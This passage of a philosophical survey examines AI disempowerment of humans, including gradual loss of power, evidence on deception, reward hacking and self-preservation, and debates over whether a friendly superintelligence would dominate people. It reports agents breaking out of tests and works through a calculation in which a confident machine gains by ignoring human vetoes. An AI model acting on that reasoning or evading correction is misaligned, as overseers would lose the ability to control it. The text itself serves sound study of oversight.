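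Competition supports the gradual argument better. Suppose the heads of ten companies would all like to review their systems' major decisions, but reviews take a week and customers leave for faster rivals. Each gives up the reviews for fear that the others will. They would all prefer an agreement to keep the reviews, but they would need a way to catch anyone who broke it, and the fastest company would want something in return for slowing down. According to the notes, leaders are likely to manage this because they deal with one another repeatedly and can punish violations later. That is plausible for ten companies, but it becomes less plausible if there are ten thousand.

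The notes also question whether handing decisions to AI means losing control at all, since a well-aligned system might choose better than people would and so bring about more of what they want. Similarly, the traveller reached her friend's wedding because an assistant had rebooked her flight. But she knew what she wanted and could see whether she was getting it. Citizens whose government had handed its budget to AI would need some way to judge the budget and change it.

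Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that votes, strikes and protests may weaken before people see the need to use them. If a country waited to act until most workers were dispensable, their threat to stop work would no longer have much effect.

The argument that most people could lose power is much stronger than the argument that everyone could. The difference affects which remedies are possible, because if some owners stay in charge, the public can at least try to tax, sue or bargain with them.

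### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

People can lose power in some respects while keeping it in others. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. People are dominated if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they can no longer build good daily lives, with enough food, a home and friends, and disenfranchised if they lose their influence over how civilisation develops. Bales agrees that people can be dominated by power that is never used, but concentrates on cases where AI systems use it, because he thinks those are less clear.

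In one of his scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Life on Earth could go well, so nobody would be incapacitated, but humanity would have no say in most of what happened.

Bales assumes a takeover by AI systems that seek power for their own goals. His terms can also describe what might happen when systems obey their operators, as in the last two columns of this table.

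| | AI systems take over | A few people use obedient systems | Institutions stop needing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems force people to work or stop them from resisting | The group can punish anyone and answers to nobody | A state can ignore its citizens, or competition leaves nobody able to help them |
| Incapacitation | AI systems take the resources that people need | The group cuts off its opponents' income | Food and housing cost more than people can pay |
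| Disenfranchisement | AI systems decide how society develops | The group decides, and everyone else loses their say | Elections continue but change very little |

AI can become more capable without making people less powerful. If a researcher cures a cancer, she gains money and her patients gain years of life, so both have more "power to", the ability to achieve things. Bales argues that it is a mistake to infer human disempowerment from the growth of this ability in AI systems alone. One also has to show that the systems would use it against people or gain it at people's expense.

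He thinks the argument that AI systems would dominate people is strongest if the systems are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to overpower people but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. A much stronger system would have little reason to dominate people. The argument is also clearer if force works better than trade, which it may not. People could fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own, so an AI system might do better by trading with them.

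The same reasoning applies to human rulers with obedient AI systems. A ruler who doesn't need people's work has less reason to force them to work, but also less reason to keep them fed.

The danger of incapacitation or disenfranchisement depends heavily on how many resources AI systems' goals require. A system that has to advise on one share trade in the next minute needs few resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more. Bales considers the arguments for expecting systems to have insatiable goals speculative, and concludes that the question is unsettled.

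He mentions that many systems with modest goals could together do as much harm as one with a vast goal, as locusts can strip a field although each eats little. He leaves this aside because it would need its own paper. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a similar possibility, so his doubts about insatiable systems don't refute their argument.

### Losing control when no AI gains it

Chin and colleagues hold that AI can disrupt people's ability to set and achieve goals without gaining any control itself, and that systems far below superhuman ability can do so. They reject the common picture of control as something that passes from one party to another. They apply their account to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole, using an invented case for each to show how this might happen.

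A woman is applying for jobs with employers who use AI to sort applications, because applicants use AI to send hundreds of them. She gets no replies, so she can't tell whether to change her CV, her salary demand or her line of work. Every program does what its operator asked and none of them controls her career, but she has lost control of her search because she gets no useful feedback.

A town council wants to know what residents think of a new road. It used to receive 200 letters and read them all. Now AI assistants draft letters for 40,000 residents, and many letters contain arguments their senders never considered. The council can't read them all, and a summary would partly reflect what the assistants had suggested. The council has lost some control over its decisions, although no assistant favors or opposes the road.

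Suppose each grain-importing country has an AI system that buys grain early when it detects signs of a shortage. A dry month in one region sets off all the systems, prices double, and poor countries can't buy enough. Each system has served its own country, but humanity as a whole has no institution that could tell them all to wait.

Control also exists at different levels, and Chin and colleagues argue that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The woman may lose control of her job search and still control her income, if she can open a shop. A country might lose track of its grain market but still store enough grain to feed everyone.

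### Active and passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report of 2025 calls a loss of control "active" when AI systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. It calls the loss "passive" when people hand important decisions to AI, perhaps because of competition or trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for them to oversee. An example would be a ministry that lets AI set its budget because nobody can follow the calculations any more, even if the ministry could still switch the system off.

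Researchers have much more experimental evidence about the behaviours that could lead to active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it. For each study, three reviewers judged whether the test measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

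They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the properties:

- strategic deception
- reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task
- agency
- persuasion
- self-preservation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries the wrong goal from training into new situations

Two studies on autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself without help, had conflicting results, and the reviewers called the evidence "speculative". The evidence on situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself, was slightly negative.

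Their overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they don't include the agents that left their test at OpenAI a year later. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, and influential studies tend to report striking results. That bias should have made the evidence look stronger, but the verdict was still cautious.

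The review deliberately excludes passive loss of control and defines loss of control as a developer's inability to reliably predict or steer its system. Under this definition, nobody would have lost control if a company steered its systems perfectly while millions of people lost their livelihoods and political influence. The review is therefore not evidence for or against gradual disempowerment.

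### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will escape people's control or quickly displace them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. An invention has to become a useful product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which takes much longer than building a more capable model.

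They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People have become far more powerful than their ancestors mostly because of better tools, not better brains. On this view, a highly capable AI system has little power until someone gives it access to bank accounts, machines or networks. People can therefore limit its power without limiting its intelligence.

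Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there are many forms of control between trusting a system completely and having a person approve everything it does. Engineers already limit a system's access to what a task requires, monitor it, audit it, and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. A company could let AI pay invoices, for example, but cap each one at $500 and freeze the account after ten unusual payments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of setting tasks for AI and supervising it, so people would keep a role in the economy.

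The break-in at Hugging Face can support either side. Since OpenAI says its usual safeguards would have flagged what the agents did, a defender of the "normal technology" view could conclude that ordinary controls work when people apply them. A critic could answer that one of the leading AI companies did not apply them in time, and that less careful companies probably won't either. The incident provides no evidence of how quickly AI will replace workers, which matters more to the gradual argument.

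Ordinary controls also don't determine who has power over whom. The cap on payments protects the company that sets it, and an audit helps citizens only if someone acts on it for them. Narayanan and Kapoor count inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power among the risks of AI as a normal technology, and they warn that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies could concentrate power further. So they disagree with Davidson and his colleagues much more about how powerful AI will become, and how soon, than about the danger of letting only a few control it.

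Their reply to gradual disempowerment depends mainly on how fast AI spreads and on the new jobs. If AI spreads over fifty years, voters and unions have time to adapt. But if one person can supervise the work that a hundred used to do, the other 99 need something else to offer, and slow change doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

### Can anyone measure human power?

Finding out whether people are losing power requires a way to measure it. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in single conversations with a chatbot, but such conversations can't show whether citizens have less influence on their government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several indicators, including labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These warning signs are useful but ambiguous. For example, a law may be complex because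 its subject is complex.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham take a more formal approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They want a quantity that AI systems could themselves try to increase. In simplified form, one person's power is

Power = log₂ Σ p(g)^ζ

Here *g* is a goal the person might have, and *p*(*g*) is the chance that she would achieve it if she tried. The sum covers a wide range of possible goals, so nobody has to guess which ones she has. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable success count for more than a gamble.

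Suppose that ζ is 2 and that a woman might want to live in any of four towns. If she were certain to be able to move to whichever she chose, the sum would be 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and her power would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a housing shortage cut her chance to 50% for each town, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, and her power would be zero bits. If she were certain of getting into two of the towns and had no chance in the others, she would have 1 bit. Her average chance across the four towns is 50% in the last two cases, but she has more power when she can rely on some of them.

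Heitzig and Potham then combine people's scores, now and in the future, so that a gain for someone with little power counts for more than the same gain for someone with a lot. A system that followed this measure would have a reason not to help a small group take power from everyone else. They also want systems to increase the total "softly" rather than maximize it, because any formula may be slightly wrong.

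The calculation needs a model of the world that predicts what would happen if people pursued each goal. The model has to allow for their mistakes, their limited knowledge and the social norms they follow. Such a model is feasible for a small simulated world, but for a country it would contain many disputed assumptions about economics and politics. Whoever chose those assumptions would have considerable influence over the result.

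The score also depends on how the goals are listed. If an analyst divided each of the four towns into a north and a south side, and the woman could certainly move to either, her score would rise from 2 bits to 3 although her situation hadn't changed. The list could also include towns where nobody would want to live. And because the formula only adds up what she could achieve, her score would be the same if advertising had persuaded her to want a particular town.

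The score also doesn't measure who could take her options away. Suppose the woman can live in any of the four towns because the law entitles her to, while her cousin can do so because a company that owns all the housing allows it. If the model predicts that neither the law nor the company's policy will change, she and her cousin get the same score.

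## Would a benevolent superintelligent machine still dominate people?

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues that under a superintelligence, however kind it was, all of humanity would be like someone who can live where she likes only because a company allows it. She has plenty of options, but would lose them if the company withdrew permission. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. Sparrow says he can't judge how likely anyone is to build one, but assumes for the sake of argument that it could happen fairly soon.

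In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who take this danger seriously study how to make such a machine friendly, so that it keeps caring about people's interests. Sparrow thinks that people would be unfree even if this work succeeded completely.

### The pets of kind owners

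His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A friendly superintelligence could interfere with people's choices without regard to their interests.
2. Anything with that capacity dominates people, even if it never uses it.
3. People should not want anything to dominate them.
4. So it is not enough to make a superintelligence friendly.

Suppose a superintelligent machine runs an island's power stations, farms and hospitals so well that nobody is poor and few people are ill. One islander likes to sail alone in winter. The machine could stop her by locking the harbour gates, but it never has and does not want to. In Sparrow's view, she still sails only with its permission, as a dog roams the house only because its kind owner lets it.

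The first premise follows from the common assumption that a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power. The second comes from Pettit's conditions for domination, which Sparrow applies to a machine. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defends this part of his theory by distinguishing what an agent can do from what might happen. The machine can lock the harbour tonight, so it has power over the islander now, however unlikely it is to use that power. Somebody might also build such a machine on the next island, but nothing dominates the people there yet, and they need to worry only in proportion to how likely that is.

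A superintelligence could more plausibly dominate people than a feed's ranking program, which seemed a poor candidate because it has no will of its own. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of them. He adds that an agent can dominate someone only if it knows about its power. A machine that could run an island would probably meet both conditions.

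The political philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, thinks people have a stronger objection to ranking beneath another person than to being in another's power. Only a natural person can rank above someone, so the machine couldn't rank above the islander, though people acting through it could. Pettit illustrates the difference with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had only goodwill towards his wife, and even regretted the power the law gave him over her, Kolodny's complaint would disappear but Pettit's would remain. Readers who think Nora would still have a serious complaint have a reason to accept Sparrow's second premise, while those who disagree may see little wrong with the friendly machine.

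Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", under which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats try to please their owners. Being fond of their machine and joking with it wouldn't show that the islanders were free, because the test is whether people have good reason to be fearful or deferential. Someone who is brave or unaware of the machine's power may have good reason to fear it without feeling afraid.

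Sparrow concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, and he ends by questioning whether people should research AI at all. His argument doesn't quite support that broader doubt, because it doesn't apply to a program that reads X-rays unless work on such programs makes superintelligence more likely. A strong reason also isn't necessarily decisive, and Sparrow grants that people might in some circumstances do well to become a machine's pets. If the machine could cure most diseases, the islanders would have to weigh their health against their freedom, and his premises provide no way to do that.

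### What if the machine asked first?

A friendly machine might consult people before acting and then carry out their decisions, like a good civil service. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it.

If the machine could ignore the islanders' votes without facing any consequences, a vote to keep the harbour open all winter would only be advice, even if the machine followed every vote they ever held.

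### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why the best case matters by imagining a passenger deciding whether to board a plane. Normally the best outcome is a safe arrival, and she boards if a crash is unlikely enough. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, she could refuse without asking about the odds. If Sparrow is right, even the best outcome of superintelligence is bad enough that we could refuse it on the same grounds.

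Luck tests the argument by putting God in the machine's place. He assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly superintelligence, and could intervene in the world but may never do so. He finds that all of Sparrow's reasons apply to God too, because God's goodness doesn't check God's power, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who wants God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, since together they imply that we should want God not to exist.

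Luck rejects the claim behind the third premise, that people should want to be free. This claim comes first in his own version of the argument. He thinks people should want to be free only up to a point, or "optimally" free, which leaves room for a dominator that interferes when interfering is right. He can therefore agree with Sparrow that the machine would dominate the islanders and still not object to it.

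To support this, Luck describes a future in which people have become so decadent and fearful that they plan to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. A superintelligence that can't act against human interests would let them destroy or enslave all other sentient life, while one that can would stop them. Luck thinks the second is clearly the better machine. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy.

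The alien example supports a much smaller power than the one Luck's machine has. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, which are choices that everyone can enjoy at the same time. Destroying one's neighbours isn't such a choice, so republicans needn't mind a power that could only prevent it. But whatever enabled the machine to stop a war fleet would also enable it to stop one woman's boat. The example of parents has a similar limit, since children grow up and courts can intervene against cruel parents. Luck says he isn't arguing that adults are like children, only that domination is sometimes permissible.

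The comparison with God is a good test of whether power alone amounts to domination, because it holds goodwill fixed and changes only who has the power. It is a worse guide to what people should build. Luck describes a God who can't fail to be good, whereas a machine may turn out worse than its makers intended. People can also hope that God exists without putting anyone at risk, but a laboratory that builds a superintelligence puts everybody at risk. And the comparison won't persuade people who don't want God to exist. Some philosophers of religion treat God's power over people as a problem for belief in a good God.

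Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the machine works, and even more so if they don't. The second point is hard to dispute, because if the machine locked the harbour one night, islanders who couldn't follow its reasoning would have only its word that it had a good reason. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

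### A machine that could not will harm

Perhaps engineers could build a machine that was unable to want to harm anyone. Such a machine would seem to lack the capacity that worries Sparrow, since it could never decide to use its strength against people.

Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if a superintelligent machine never wanted to harm them, because it could still do so if it wanted to. In his view, they would remain free if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such fixed desires would count as a real agent.

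The doubt about agency isn't very convincing. As Luck points out, most people probably can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they aren't agents. A machine might have many more such limits than a person, but it is unclear how many would stop it from being an agent.

A bigger problem is that a machine unable to will harm could still interfere. It might lock the harbour because it cared about the islander and thought she would drown. It would then be acting on its own view of her interests instead of hers, which Pettit considers a plain case of domination. To leave her free, it would have to be unable to overrule her in her own affairs, even for her own good.

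If the machine was limited in this way, whether it still dominates the islander depends on what keeps the limit in place. If the machine can rewrite its own motives, the limit lasts only as long as the machine chooses to keep it, so she still depends on the machine's will. If a group of engineers can rewrite them, the engineers have power over her through the machine. If neither the machine nor anyone else can rewrite them, she doesn't depend on anyone's continuing goodwill, and it is hard to say who dominates her.

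The reply therefore succeeds for a machine whose motives nobody can change. Such a machine would still be dangerous, because its makers have to define "her own affairs" in advance and nobody could correct a slight error in the definition. Sparrow also warns that fixed motives make this kind of error more serious.

### A machine that people can switch off

If people can correct or stop the machine, there seems to be a check on its power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its developers or users try to correct it, or more generally if it helps keep them informed and in control. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal. In one of its examples, an agent closes a fridge door someone left open. Even if that person wanted the food to get warm, closing the door does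 little harm, because they can easily warm it later.

Suppose the islanders have a switch that shuts their machine down. The switch gives them a real check on the machine's power if the machine can't stop them from using it, but if it could disable the switch and chooses not to, they are again relying on its goodwill. People would rely on a corrigible superintelligence's goodwill in the same way if it could outwit any attempt to restrain it.

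*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a superintelligence with a central bank. Central banks act independently, but legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. When an institution has too much power, people can reform its rules or replace its officials. A superintelligence would have power because it was so much more capable than its overseers, and reforming the rules would not close that gap. Formal authority to override it would not be enough if the overseers could not use that authority in practice.

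Some researchers hope to make a machine accept correction by leaving it uncertain about its goal, so that it has to learn what people want from their behaviour. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could help, and when it might stop helping. Suppose the machine plans to rebuild the harbour. It estimates a 60% chance that this would leave the islanders 10 points better off and a 40% chance that it would leave them 10 points worse off. It also estimates that the islanders judge such plans correctly 80% of the time.

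| How sure the machine is that the plan is good | Expected value if it goes ahead | Expected value if the islanders can veto the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4.8 − 0.8 = 4 |
| 95% | 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 | 7.6 − 0.1 = 7.5 |

If the machine is 60% sure that a plan is good, it does better by its own standards if it lets the islanders veto the plan, because they will probably catch a bad one. If it is 95% sure, it expects them to block more good plans than bad ones, so it does better by ignoring them. A machine that knew far more than the islanders might often be that sure. A machine whose only aim was to remain correctable wouldn't have this reason to overrule them, but the islanders would need to know that its training had given it that aim.

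People also have to be able to switch the machine off without causing serious harm. Kuilman's worry about entrenchment applies here, since hardly anyone would dare to stop even a perfectly obedient machine if doing so would make hospitals fail within an hour.

Finally, somebody has to control the machine. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if the people are powerful enough to resist their government, they are also powerful enough to dominate any individual. Republicans usually reply that a scattered crowd can't count on its members to act together, but that reply doesn't apply to a board of five people who can shut the machine down and tell it what to do. If nobody can check the board, it dominates the islanders through the machine, and a more obedient machine would only increase the board's power.

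### When is it wrong to control a machine?

The discussion so far suggests that people should want as much control over a superintelligence as they can get. Sven Nyholm, the philosopher who divides control into several dimensions, questioned this in 2022. He contrasted the familiar problem that people might lose control of AI with a "new control problem" of determining when complete control over robots and AI is clearly a good thing.

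Nyholm starts from how people value control elsewhere in life. They admire self-control, which many philosophers consider good in itself, as part of virtue, autonomy or dignity, but they condemn control over other people, with slavery as the extreme case. The value of controlling an AI system therefore depends on what the system is or represents. If a hospital uses a program to pursue the hospital's aims, the program extends the hospital's agency, and controlling it is a kind of self-control. If a robot is a person or represents one, controlling it completely is wrong or represents something wrong. People would then face a dilemma, since losing control of the robot might be dangerous.

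One of Nyholm's examples is the humanoid robot that Elon Musk presented in August 2021. Musk promised that it would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to outrun. It had a human shape but no face or clear personality, and Nyholm worries that people could easily treat it like a slave. He advises engineers not to build humanoid robots without a strong reason. There may be such a reason for Kaspar, a robot that therapists have used in experimental treatment of autistic children.

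The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that people don't and shouldn't seek complete control. Even a jealous man who wants to choose his partner's friends doesn't want to decide how often she blinks. At most, people want "considerable" control, which is extensive and robust enough for the situation.

Vacek also denies that considerable control over another person is wrong by default. Society expects parents, teachers and the leaders of research projects to have it, within the limits of their roles. An employer may check that an employee does her work properly but may not interfere with her religion. Vacek applies the same idea to a robot that provides emotional support. People may control it to make sure it is safe and therapeutic, but they probably shouldn't make it say slurs or hurt anyone.

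These examples show that control over others can be acceptable, but the roles alone don't explain why. An employee can usually resign, complain or sue, so she doesn't depend entirely on her employer's goodwill. A robot has none of these protections, though it needs them only if things can go well or badly for it. In that case, limiting its owner to a role won't help it much unless somebody enforces the limit.

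### Robots that look like people, and AI that has interests

One worry is about what people express, and perhaps what habits they form, when they order around a machine that looks human. The other is that the machine might have interests of its own, in which case its owners could wrong it.

| | It has no interests | It has interests |
|---|---|---|
| It looks like a person | Controlling it may represent something wrong, but nobody wrongs the machine | Both worries apply |
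| It doesn't look like a person | Neither worry applies | Its owners could wrong it without noticing |

Nyholm's argument is mainly about robots' resemblance to humans. He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike consciousness and emotions, although philosophers such as Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take the possibility seriously. Resemblance matters less in some settings. For example, engineers smash human-shaped crash-test dummies into walls, and nobody takes this as approval of road deaths, because the purpose is to save lives.

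A company can remove the worry about resemblance by giving its robot a different shape. That would not help a system with interests, which might run in a data centre and have no body. People would have to study the system itself to find out whether it has interests, because its appearance doesn't show whether it does.

If the island's machine had interests, the republican argument could apply in the other direction. People who could delete it on a whim would have the same kind of unchecked power over it that Sparrow fears it would have over them. He says there is a "profound tension" between an AI's freedom and people's freedom. Pettit treats domination as a serious ill only when natural persons suffer it, so anyone who wanted to protect a machine from domination would have to extend his theory.

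### What should overseers be able to do?

Sparrow's argument supports keeping the ability to correct or stop even a well-disposed system, because people without that ability depend on the system's goodwill. Even people who don't share his idea of freedom have reason to keep it, since a machine might misjudge what people want despite meaning well, or might not mean well at all. These reasons all favour a way to correct or stop the machine that works even if it resists and that people can use without serious harm to themselves. Sparrow's argument also requires that those who hold this power answer to everyone else.

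Luck's example of the attack on alien civilisations is a reason to limit people's control, since they could use an obedient machine to commit an atrocity. But a machine can refuse to help without being able to stop anyone. The islanders' machine could decline to build a war fleet and still let them shut it down. The islanders might then build the fleet themselves, so this would give less protection than Luck wants, but the machine wouldn't need the power to overrule them.

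Other arguments limit how people should exercise control without denying that they should have it. A machine that obeys every command can be unsafe. Nyholm illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop and it brakes in the middle of a motorway. The passenger needs to be able to end the journey, but the car should be able to find a safe place to stop.

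If a system might have interests, its overseers could pause it and save its state instead of deleting it. They could also be required to justify any permanent deletion to an outside body. They would still be able to stop a dangerous system immediately.
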